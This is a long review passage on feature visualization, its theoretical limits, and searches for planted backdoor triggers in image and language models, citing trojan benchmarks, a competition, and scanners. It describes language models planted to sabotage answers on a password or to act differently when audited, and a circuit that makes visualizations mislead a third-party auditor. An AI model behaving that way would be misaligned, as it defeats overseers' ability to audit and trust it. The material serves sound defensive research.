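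Geirhos and colleagues picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten images for each class's output unit in InceptionV1, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They recorded the activations in every layer for these images and for photographs that the network had classified correctly. To compare two images at one layer, they computed the rank correlation between the two lists of activations, which is high when the same entries are large in both. Let r_vis be the average correlation between a class's visualizations and its photographs, r_same the average between photographs of the same class, and r_diff the average between photographs of different classes. The layer's score is

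(r_vis − r_diff)/(r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means the visualizations resemble airplane photographs as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means they resemble airplane photographs no more than pictures of cats or pizzas do.

The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a mismatch in the earliest layers, which respond to simple patterns. But they argue that a good visualization should match photographs in the middle and later layers, where units respond to more complex features, such as parts of objects.

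To test whether any unusual image would score badly, they recomputed the two baselines with other collections of photographs. One of them, NINCO, contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs from the same NINCO class still resembled each other much more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the low scores, though a much larger departure from photographs might.

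### What a high or low score means

Some of the mismatch may come from layout. The lists have a separate entry for every position in the image, over 800,000 entries in the largest layer. A visualization that scatters pieces of airplane across the frame will therefore match poorly even if it activates the right channels. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much layout contributes to the mismatch. The scaling also magnifies noise where r_same and r_diff are close, so Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the gap was under 0.01 and smoothed the curve.

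A harder problem is that shared context raises the score. Airplane photographs resemble each other partly because many of them contain sky. Supporters of synthesized images value them for leaving out such context, but leaving it out would probably lower an image's score.

The check can also miss a misleading picture. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a dataset in which all cows stand on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic image of cows on grass would pass the check, even though it suggests that the unit responds to cows. They therefore consider passing necessary for a trustworthy method but not sufficient. The sky example suggests that passing isn't strictly necessary either, so a low score is a reason to suspect a picture but doesn't prove it wrong.

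Geirhos and colleagues note that dataset exemplars pass the test by definition, because they are photographs and the network processes them as such. Passing therefore doesn't show whether a photograph of a bird on a branch will lead people to the right label.

Similar activations also do not show that the network's output depends on them in the same way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) makes a related comparison for heatmaps that mark the important regions of an image. It measures how well activations match in each layer, but uses a separate intervention to establish what the output depends on.

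### Later methods and the check

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run the check. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so for a method that starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximizes

s(x) − λ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the list of activations in a chosen layer. The penalty keeps the network's response at that layer close to its response to the photograph. On a version of the check that averages correlations over all layers, conventional visualizations again did badly. The new images resembled photographs of their class even more than those photographs resembled each other.

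That surprising result may arise because the activations for each airplane photograph consist of a shared airplane pattern plus unrelated detail. If so, two photographs whose activations correlate at 0.25 would each correlate at 0.5 with the shared pattern, and an image with activations close to that pattern would match the photographs better than they match each other. An average skeleton resembles real skeletons more than they resemble one another for the same reason.

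The method's setup partly guarantees its success, because the search starts from a photograph and the penalty limits the kind of difference the check measures. The images drifted back toward conventional visualizations when the penalty's weight, λ, was 0. Setting λ too high improved the match in early layers but worsened it in later ones.

The images can still mislead. When the researchers pushed a photograph of an iguana toward "school bus", the search added bus-like details, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the photograph. They recommend a mask that shows changes only in regions that contributed to the original response. They also tested whether people could predict a unit's responses to photographs unlike its top exemplars. People were right 58.4% of the time with the new images, 55.9% with top exemplars and 50.3% with neither. The paper reports a significant advantage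 (p = .021), which is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about 5 points.

VITAL should also do well on the check, since it builds images by matching their activations to those of photographs. Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison for five dog breeds at the last layer before the output. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, images from the Fourier method fell on a single point away from all the photographs, whereas VITAL's fell in the middle of the right breed's cluster. Images from DeepInversion, an older method that also matches activation statistics, fell in the right clusters too, though not consistently in the middle. It is hard to see a dog in these images, so evidently an image can produce activations similar to those of photographs without being recognizable to people.

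The main comparison by Zhou and colleagues matched methods only by how strongly their images activated the chosen feature. Activation strength gives no information about the layers before that feature.

### What the two extremes guarantee

Better synthesis can't overcome the limits that Geirhos and colleagues proved, because their theory already assumes a perfect search. This search finds x_max, the image with the highest activation of all possible images, and x_min, the one with the lowest. The researcher also knows their activations, s_max and s_min. Geirhos and colleagues ask how well the researcher can predict the activation s(x) of any other image x from these four facts.

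One can always guess the midpoint, (s_max + s_min)/2, without looking at either picture. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range,

(s_max − s_min)/2

The main theorem is that no other way of using the four facts can guarantee a smaller error without strong extra knowledge about the unit. For any unit and any rule that makes predictions from these facts, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

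The proof uses pairs of functions like these, whose input x lies between 0 and 1:

s₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

s₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

Both functions go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. But s₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs, while s₂ climbs immediately and has already reached 1 at x = 0.5. Any prediction for x = 0.5 is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Each function has a flat stretch that ties with one of its extremes. Tilting those stretches slightly removes the ties and barely changes the numbers.)

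Knowing that s comes from a neural network doesn't help, because a tiny network can compute either function exactly. Knowing that the network was trained doesn't help either, because for either function, one can invent data for which it is the best possible fit. Geirhos and colleagues went through a series of stronger assumptions to see which would help.

| What one knows about s, besides its extremes | What the extremes guarantee elsewhere |
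|---|---|
| Nothing | No better than the midpoint |
| A neural network computes it, trained or not | No better than the midpoint |
| It consists of straight pieces | No better than the midpoint |
| It never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase | No better than the midpoint |
| It is convex (it curves only upward) | Errors of a quarter of the range remain possible |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | Better than the midpoint only if that rate is low |
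| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No general guarantee |
| It is a straight line in one input, or constant | Everything |

They also considered an easier question, whether s(x) is closer to the highest or the lowest activation. The same assumptions fall short there too.

The guarantee in the row about a known rate might apply to adversarially trained networks, since a limit on how fast activations change goes together with resistance to small changes in the input. Consistent with this, people predicted one such network better than its ordinary counterpart. But nobody has shown that adversarial training lowers the rate enough for the guarantee to apply.

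### A bird, a branch and two inputs

Weighted sums are the simplest functions that a network computes, and even they can defeat the method. Let x₁ be the amount of bird in an image and x₂ the amount of branch, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that a unit's activation is

s(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + b·x₂

where a and b are positive and add up to 1. Every such unit has its highest activation, 1, at (1, 1), a full bird on a full branch. Every such unit has its lowest activation, 0, at (0, 0), where there is neither. A perfect search therefore returns the same two pictures and the same two activations whatever a is.

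For a bird without a branch, however, s(1, 0) = a. If a = 0.9, the activation is 0.9, and "bird" is a reasonable label. If a = 0.1, the activation is 0.1, and the unit mostly responds to branches. Nothing about the two extremes distinguishes these cases. (Geirhos and colleagues prove their result for weighted sums with extremes at other corners, and mistakenly list this arrangement as one where the extremes reveal the whole function. Correcting the mistake only strengthens their conclusion.)

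If s has a single input and its graph is a straight line, two values determine it everywhere. For example, if s(0) = 0.2 and s(1) = 0.8, then s(0.5) must be 0.5. But an image supplies about 150,000 inputs, so two values don't determine even a linear s for most other images.

The example also limits the main argument for synthesized images, which is that the search leaves out whatever doesn't cause the response. The search does leave out the branch if b = 0. But if b is slightly above 0, adding more branch always raises the activation a little, so the search continues until the branch is complete. The most activating image thus shows which features help activate the unit, but not how much each one helps.

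A constraint on the search can solve this problem. Suppose the researcher holds the overall size of the input, √(x₁² + x₂²), at 1 instead of letting each input go up to 1. The best input is then proportional to (a, b). For a = 0.9 it is about (0.99, 0.11), a strong bird with a faint branch, and for a = 0.1 it is the reverse. Geirhos and colleagues mention this possibility in a remark on regularization. Here, ruling out some images reveals more about the unit, so constraints don't always hide part of the answer. But researchers can read the weights off the image only if they already know that the unit computes a weighted sum, and units deep in a network don't compute one.

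### The same limit for top photographs

The difficulty remains when photographs replace the synthesized image. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently, even close to those peaks.

This can happen with ordinary data, as in the example of the bird and the branch. Whenever x₁ = x₂, the activation equals x₁, whatever a is. If every photograph in a collection contains as much branch as bird, the bird unit and the branch unit will have identical activations on each photograph, and so will rank the photographs identically. A single photograph of a bird in flight would be enough to determine a, again assuming the unit computes a weighted sum.

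If we know nothing about a function, no finite number of tests can guarantee what it does on an untested input. The result for black boxes therefore applies to any finite set of images, however they are chosen, and is less specific to feature visualization than it first appears.

If a label correctly predicts a unit's response to 300 randomly drawn photographs, one can be about 95% confident that the label fails on fewer than 1% of photographs from the same source, whatever function the unit computes. Extreme images don't support even this limited claim, because they aren't a random sample.

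### Worst cases and typical networks

The theorems describe the worst case. They show that misleading units are possible, not that training often produces them. Under the theorems, a prediction rule also fails if it is badly wrong about even one possible image, so a visualization could fail by this standard and still lead to correct predictions for nearly every photograph.

The result for trained networks is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers any function that best fits some set of data, including data invented for the purpose. Real classifiers learn from photographs, which may favor units that behave similarly at peak activation and elsewhere.

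Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is a worst-case analysis, but they argue that it is relevant because their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily produce. In some experiments, people used synthesized images to predict responses better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues think those people's assumptions happened to suit those units and would fail for other units with the same visualizations. An observer currently can't know in advance which kind of unit a visualization comes from. How often training produces each kind is an open problem, and the researchers expect that solving it would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

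Whoever controls a model can deliberately make its visualizations misleading while leaving its ordinary behavior almost unchanged.

The evidence is mixed for networks that nobody has manipulated. Above-chance predictions show that the extremes carry some information about real units. But people who had seen only synthesized images did little better than guessing on less extreme photographs, as one would expect if a peak carries little information about the rest of the function. The language model in *From Activation to Intervention* was wrong in at least a quarter of cases when given only top exemplars.

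Geirhos and colleagues also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to interpret. They took 84 InceptionV1 units that already had scores for how well people could predict them, started searches from each unit's top 20 photographs, and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. The gradient of a weighted sum would never change direction. Units whose gradients changed direction less at the start of the search were easier for people to predict (the correlation between angle and score was −0.36). But how far the whole search strayed from a straight line was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.02). The researchers regard the evidence as very preliminary.

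A more direct test would be to look for the theorem's counterexamples in ordinary trained networks. Researchers could take many thousands of units, find pairs with nearly identical visualizations, and compare their activations on randomly drawn photographs. If the activations nearly always agreed, a visualization would be good evidence about how a unit responds to photographs, despite the theorem. If they often disagreed, that would mean ordinary training produces the misleading cases too, and that even a perfect visualization is often not enough to determine how a unit behaves.

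## Finding behavior that the dataset does not show

The theorems about extreme images concern predictions for every possible input, but a safety reviewer often needs to know only whether any input triggers a particular unwanted behavior. One example is enough to show that such an input exists, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. The strongest argument for synthesis over exemplars is that it can produce this example even if nobody has collected it, while sorting photographs by activation can only find images already in the dataset.

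It is hard to measure how often synthesis finds behavior that the dataset does not show, because nobody has a complete list of a network's flaws. Researchers therefore plant flaws themselves. A *trojan*, or backdoor, is a planted association between a *trigger* in the input and a behavior the network wouldn't otherwise show. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can score other people's attempts to find it.

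### Twelve planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. Four responded to a small picture pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji. Four responded to a style applied to the whole photograph, such as wood grain. The other four responded to an ordinary object in the scene. For example, a fork could make the network classify the image as a cicada. The pasted pictures and styles worked on 82 to 100% of test images, and the ordinary objects on 31 to 43%.

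The researchers then tried nine synthesis tools, seven from earlier work and two of their own. They gave each tool the class that the trojan produced, but not the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at its ten best images for each trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best tool led people to the right answer 49% of the time, and no tool helped with the styles.

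Stronger priors seem to have helped. Two tools visualized the output unit of the trojan's class. One adjusted Fourier coefficients and failed. The other drew the image with a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position, which favors smooth shapes, and it was among the best. Two tools that used a trained generator to make patches for pasting into photographs were also among the best. An older tool that made similar patches with only a smoothness penalty ranked between the best and the worst.

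Visualizing internal neurons worked less well than visualizing the output unit, even though Casper and colleagues chose the neurons that most increased the trojan's class. They suggest that a network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that pictures of single neurons mostly add distractions. People scored highest when they saw the images from all nine tools together, though not by a significant margin. The researchers recommend combining tools because each has a different prior.

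The benchmark did not include dataset exemplars, so it doesn't compare them directly with synthesis. Exemplars could not have revealed a pasted emoji, because no photograph contains it. But forks do appear in ImageNet photographs, although "fork" isn't a class. A reviewer who looked through the photographs that the network mistook for cicadas might have noticed the forks.

But having the right photograph may not be enough. The researchers also ran photographs containing the pasted triggers through 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an image. Most of these tools struggled to mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

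### A competition with secret triggers

A competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, invited researchers to beat the 49% record or to identify four additional triggers, all ordinary objects, that the organizers had planted and kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the entrants' guesses. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

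| Entry | What it produces | Triggers identified |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a trained generator | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | A list of words | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Optimized patches, redrawn by a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Images made with a weak prior | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Real pictures that fool the network when pasted in | 1 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 also set the new record with the public, so a method with a strong prior did well in both parts. But Prototype Generation missed only the potted plant, which its designers took for a Christmas tree. SNAFUE, which can show only real pictures, did worst. There were only four triggers, and the five entries differ in many ways, so the results can't isolate the effect of the prior.

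Prototype Generation uses a weak prior to avoid details that look sensible but don't reflect what the network learned. But when it was used to maximize the activation of the trojan's class, the class's normal features tended to crowd out subtler ones, including the trigger. Changing the objective reduced the problem but did not remove it. A search for the highest activation can therefore miss a rare response even when the prior permits it. RFLA-Gen2 and FEUD both penalize patches that resemble the class itself, so that the trigger can appear.

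*TextCAVs* (2024) uses CLIP to estimate which direction in the network's activations corresponds to a word, then measures how sensitive a class is to that direction. It doesn't synthesize images. To find the triggers, its designer looked for words that affected the trojaned network more than they affected an ordinary ImageNet classifier. RFLA-Gen2 also used a clean network for comparison. Both entries with perfect scores thus had a similar network known to be free of the flaw, which a reviewer of a new system usually lacks.

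IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a much larger program, TrojAI, over several years to test whether software could tell trojaned models from clean ones. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that methods that synthesize a likely trigger performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. In their published results, a randomly chosen trojaned model received a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 61 to 100% of the time. These results measure how well the software detected trojaned models, not whether a person could identify the trigger from its output.

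### Searching for text that activates a unit

A *token* (a word or word fragment) can't change gradually as a pixel can, so *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) uses the gradient only to estimate which replacements are worth trying. The method starts with 12 random tokens, tries some of the promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats this 300 times.

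Without a penalty, the result is usually gibberish. They therefore maximize

s(t) − λH(t)

where s(t) is the unit's activation on text t, and H(t) is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p over the tokens. Here p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it, so H is low for predictable text. This is the same formula as for images, with unnatural text taking the place of unnatural pictures. The method searches with eight values of λ at once and returns a range of texts, from fluent to garbled.

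Four results for one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B show the trade-off:

| Text found by the search | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 3.4 | 0.13 |
| OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and | 3.9 | 2.10 |
| Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 4.5 | 3.03 |
| UCLA section, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA | 8.8 | 3.61 |

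Ordinary text of this length averages 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. For this neuron, giving up fluency altogether adds little activation, and the fluent text is easier to learn from. For a neuron in an earlier layer, activation rose from 2.59 for fairly fluent text to 6.22 for a garbled string, so looking only at fluent text would miss most of that neuron's range.

The searches found inputs that a dataset would be unlikely to supply. One neuron responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and the search showed that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie for example". At a cross-entropy of 4, the search produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those of the top examples from 500 million tokens of text.

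This advantage did not hold in general. When Thompson and colleagues searched for text that activated random directions, their method easily beat a scan of 100 million tokens if there were no limits on the text. When they required the text to have a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the upper end for ordinary text, the scan did slightly better.

### How much fluency to require

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reported a more favorable result with 205 SAE features. Its versions of the search produced higher activations than the top dataset examples for 95 to 97% of features. GPT-4o, given those examples and a description of the feature, did so for only 17%. For a feature that seemed to respond to recent celebrities, the search found higher activations with famous people from the past, which corrected the label.

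But they accepted any text with a cross-entropy from 3 to 9, a range they chose to match human writing. People's ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy, yet the garbled string about UCLA would fall within this range. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different models to measure fluency. The high win rate therefore doesn't show that synthesis beats a dataset when the text must read naturally.

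The fluency rule can even reverse the ranking of methods. Within this range, the search with a fluency penalty beat the one without it on 92% of features. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared much the same methods on 486 features by activation alone, and the search without a penalty won on 63%. (It also had the benefit of six independent attempts.)

Cardoso and colleagues then tested whether the penalty helps readers. Three people, one of them an author, rated how clearly texts showed the patterns of 60 features. A moderate penalty made no significant difference, and stronger penalties lowered the activation. Texts that activated a feature more than any dataset example did were mostly easy to interpret, even when they were not fluent, since such texts can still repeat the relevant word.

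However, the raters had already seen each feature's top dataset examples and an explanation of the feature, so they could recognize the pattern in a jumble of tokens. A reviewer looking for an unknown trigger has no such help. The highest rating also required a text to match the dataset examples, so the ratings did not reward texts for showing something the dataset lacked.

### Triggers planted in language models

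*ContextBench* also includes ten language models with planted triggers. Some give wrong answers to science questions when the text contains a password. The search started from the unwanted behavior and looked for its trigger. It recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never recovered a two- or three-token password. It also never produced text like the system logs that made one model behave as though it were being audited.

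Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer passwords to the lack of any signal until the whole password is in place. If half a password has no effect, the gradient does not guide the search toward keeping that half. A vocabulary of 250,000 tokens has more than 60 billion possible pairs. By contrast, a search for an image of a fork can improve gradually, because a rough fork may have some effect.

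The search did much better with a target based on examples of the audit trigger. The researchers used these examples to find a matching direction in the model's activations, and searching for text along that direction produced the behavior nearly 100% of the time. This required knowing the trigger in advance, so it doesn't solve the reviewer's problem, but it suggests that the search can work well if somebody supplies the right target.

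Even a unit that responds to the trigger may not explain the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a planted sequence. Some SAE features detected the sequence almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Text synthesized to activate such a feature could reveal the trigger without showing what the trigger does.

Some searches found strings that caused the unwanted behavior but were not the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports strings with an average success rate less than 5% lower than that of the planted triggers. Most were garbled and had little or no connection in meaning to the originals. Such strings prove that the model can misbehave, which may be enough to stop a release, but they are almost no help in predicting when it would misbehave in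 ordinary use.

### A prior can hide the trigger

A penalty strong enough to prevent garbled results can also exclude the trigger. If the trigger is a random-looking password, a heavy penalty can favor a fluent sentence that activates the unit less, just as it favored the ordinary photo over the noise pattern in the four-image example. A reader who sees only the sentence will get a clear but wrong idea of what the unit responds to most.

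An image generator poses the same risk, since it can't draw what lies outside its range. The failure on styles isn't clear evidence of this limit, because tools with weak priors failed on them too. People may also find it hard to recognize a style even in a picture that contains it.

When the trigger could be anything, relying on either kind of prior alone is risky. A search with a weak prior can establish that some input produces the behavior. Stronger priors can then help find a version that a person can understand, as FEUD does when it redraws an optimized patch with a diffusion model. Researchers then have to test the new version on the network, because the redrawing may have removed whatever caused the response.

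### What a failed search shows

How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Let π be the probability of a flaw before the search, and d the probability that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a flaw becomes

π(1 − d)/(1 − πd)

If the probability that a flaw exists is 10% before a search, finding nothing lowers it to 1.1% when the search detects nine flaws in ten, but only to 9.5% when it detects one in twenty.

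Repeating a search can raise d. If each attempt independently found a one-token password 5.1% of the time, 50 attempts would find it about 93% of the time. For the longer passwords, where the search had no signal to follow, extra attempts would raise d very little.

A single search can also fail by chance. In 60 searches for text that activates the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, depending on the random start. At activations below about 5, the neuron also responds to many unrelated texts, so someone who ran one unlucky search might have missed its main function. Cardoso and colleagues found that even searches from the same starting text often diverged. Researchers who report a failed search should therefore state how many times they ran it and how often the same procedure finds known triggers.

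A success rate measured on known triggers applies only to triggers of that kind. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for triggers in text the model has memorized. The scanner worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters and raised few false alarms, though Microsoft warns that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

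*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger, and that text would not have set off the behavior.

Success also depends on whether somebody is trying to hide the flaw. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary cases. When the person planting the trigger adapted to the method, it failed in all 16 cases. In at least eight of those models, the weights still carried signs of the trigger, but the trigger no longer came first in the method's final ranking. A reviewer who knew only the first result would have mistaken a failed search for strong evidence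 of safety.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that planting tends to create a strong association between trigger and response. They also chose triggers that the public could easily recognize, and gave people eight options that included the right one. According to Microsoft, models with planted triggers tend to reproduce the data used to plant them, and often respond to partial or corrupted versions of the trigger. A flaw that a network picks up gradually from millions of ordinary examples may show none of these signs.

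Natural flaws could also be easier to find in some ways, since nobody is hiding them and their causes may be visible in the training data. For example, Offert and Bell noticed the people behind the fence in that data.

Clean networks can also look trojaned. In nine of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged 4 to 14% of the clean models. Reese and colleagues suspect that some of these models had learned accidental shortcuts that work like triggers, but they did not establish this. The misjudged models had often received stronger adversarial training than the others, so some alarms may instead result from how the detectors handle such networks. An accidental shortcut is a false alarm for a security investigator checking whether somebody tampered with a model, but a safety reviewer would still want to know about it.

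Casper and colleagues observe that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown flaws. The baseball that made a network label a grey whale as a great white shark is one of the better examples, because nobody had planted that weakness.

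## What evidence a safety claim needs

When a search finds an image that makes a network misbehave, anyone can confirm this by running the network on that image. Most safety claims about the inside of a model are harder to confirm. If a laboratory reports that a feature for deception stayed inactive throughout a test, readers have to believe that the feature responds to deception, that it rarely misses any, and that the model can't deceive people without it. The feature's top examples give some support to the first belief and almost none to the other two.

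### Five claims behind one label

Suppose the examples that most activate a unit in a language model all show somebody lying, and a researcher labels the unit "deception". Colleagues may take the label to mean that the model has a feature for deception, that the feature responds only to deception, that it responds to every instance of deception, or that it makes the model deceive people. If no unit gets such a label, they may conclude that the model has no feature for deception.

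The table shows what each kind of picture (or text, for a language model) contributes to these claims, where X is the concept and Y is the behavior. The arrangement synthesizes several sources and does not appear in any one of them.

| Claim | Strong-prior visualizations | Dataset exemplars | Unregularized visualizations | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature for X exists | Suggest a label, but the prior may have added X | Suggest a label from real cases | Rarely suggest a label | Correct predictions on new inputs, with random directions for comparison |
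| It responds only to X | Can refute the claim if the prior permits the other cause | Can refute it if the dataset contains the other cause | Can refute it if the claim covers all possible inputs | Samples from every level of activation, and inputs that resemble X but lack it |
| It catches every X | Almost nothing | Show cases it catches, never cases it misses | Almost nothing | Many inputs that contain X, chosen without looking at the unit |
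| It drives behavior Y | Supply inputs for a test | Supply inputs for a test | Supply inputs for a test | Changes to the unit's activation, with random directions as a control |
| The model has no feature for X | Can suggest a counterexample | Can suggest a counterexample | Rarely suggest one | A search with a measured success rate on similar features |

The claim that a feature exists needs the least evidence and is the least informative. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that finding neurons selective for some property means little until we know how many would appear by chance. In BERT, the examples that most activated random directions were coherent about as often as those that most activated neurons.

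Researchers sometimes use pictures alone to support the claim that a unit responds only to X. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes InceptionV1 units that respond to a contrast between fine and coarse detail. The team made visualizations with a diversity term, saw the same contrast in every image, and was "reasonably confident" that any other preference would have left signs. But even with a diversity term, a search for the highest activation can miss inputs that activate a unit more weakly.

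Samples from every level of activation can't show which of two properties a neuron represents if the two always occur together, as with the birds and branches. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a neuron makes a model translate "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el". In the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the labels "doctor" and "male" fit every example equally well. If the right label is "doctor", the model is guessing gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias, but if it is "male", the neuron only passes on the person's gender. Sentences about female doctors and male plumbers would distinguish the two labels.

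The claim that a unit catches every X needs a large number of cases. If a unit misses a share p of them, the chance that it catches n independent cases in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

and this falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/p. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 straight successes, compared with the 300 that are enough for 1%. Few concepts that worry safety reviewers come with that many verified examples.

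### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploratory but not confirmatory use. In exploratory work, researchers use a picture to form a hypothesis about what a unit responds to. A wrong hypothesis wastes some time, but a later test can expose it. In confirmatory work, the picture is itself the evidence for the claim, and a mistake may go unnoticed.

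A researcher who bases a label on nine exemplar photographs and then cites the same photographs as support has not tested the label, because it was chosen to fit them. Testing it on new images, some of them drawn at random, could show that it is wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues are firmest about audits by a third party, such as a regulator, because whoever supplies a model can tamper with its visualizations. They demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers, and D the activation of one that responds to donuts. They trained a classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesized images, which is easy because synthesis starts from noise. A new unit then computes

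A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. On a photograph, E is 1, so the first term vanishes and A equals F. During synthesis, E is 0 and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues used a classifier that distinguished synthesized images from photographs with 99.49% accuracy to give every unit in a network's last layer a misleading visualization. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical visualizations, with no change in accuracy. To do this, they added responses that switch on only above the range of activation that photographs reach, which synthesized images usually exceed.

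Exemplars would expose both tricks, since the altered units still respond normally to photographs. But Geirhos and colleagues cite other work in which researchers manipulated exemplars too. They regard their circuits as a proof of concept and don't know whether anyone will ever try this on a real auditor, but an auditor who had only pictures could not tell if someone did.

### Hypotheses that can fail

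Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. They start with an unfalsifiable one, that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function, and improve it step by step. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable but weak. It is better to predict that removing them will lower accuracy, because that concerns cause and effect. Their strongest version predicts that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes the rival hypothesis that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, in which case removing such a direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

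The claim that a model represents deception is hard to refute. A stronger version might predict that suppressing the deception feature will reduce false statements on tasks that reward lying and leave honest answers unchanged, and that suppressing a random direction by the same amount will not reduce false statements.

Interventions can mislead too. Leavitt and Morcos discuss a well-known "sentiment neuron" in a language network that could still label sentiment almost as well after other researchers removed the neuron. Several units may carry the same information, so a unit can contribute to a behavior even when removing it changes little. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that removing a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn it. To test this, they trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to particular classes. The networks mostly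 did as well without such neurons, and sometimes better. Whether a network needed to learn a unit matters less to a safety reviewer, who has to judge the network as it was trained.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires an explanation to be falsifiable and to follow the causal steps inside the model, so that it correctly predicts the activations at each layer as well as the output. The paper also gives an experimental test for its requirement that a representation be capable of error. If an activation pattern represents X, copying it into the network's activations for an input without X should make the network wrongly respond as if X were present. None of the three kinds of picture can replace this experiment.

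The same paper argues that different purposes need different levels of precision. A guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a highly accurate explanation, while a much less accurate one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. It adds that explanations of a model may not cover the behavior of a larger system, such as several models working together with tools. A reviewer could therefore have a correct label for a feature and still be unable to predict what the deployed product will do.

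Lee and colleagues add that findings should be reproducible and predict failures before they occur. They think many SAE features fall short. Changing a feature often affects several behaviors, the same change has different effects on similar inputs, and several features may seem to control one behavior. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also cite a success: strengthening features related to regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) made a model better at code that needed them. That claim is modest and has a clear test, but there is no test as convenient for a deception feature.

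### How far judgment went with curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, expected to spend a week understanding ten neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, but needed months. They divided "these neurons detect curves" into four claims: curves cause the response and don't merely accompany its cause; the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colors and textures; they have no meaningful second function; and together they cover every orientation.

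Many of the photographs that most activate one of these neurons, number 379, show clocks, so exemplars alone would have left the claim about causes in doubt. The researchers therefore calculated how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to the neuron's response to a given photograph. They then synthesized an image from those contributions, and it showed curves. Feature visualizations of the neuron itself also always showed curves, even with a diversity term.

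Cammarata looked for a second function in the neuron by sorting more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. The images came in equal numbers from each band of activation, and he couldn't see their activations as he sorted. Images that activated the neuron strongly almost always showed curves. But strong activations are rare, so the team also weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation.

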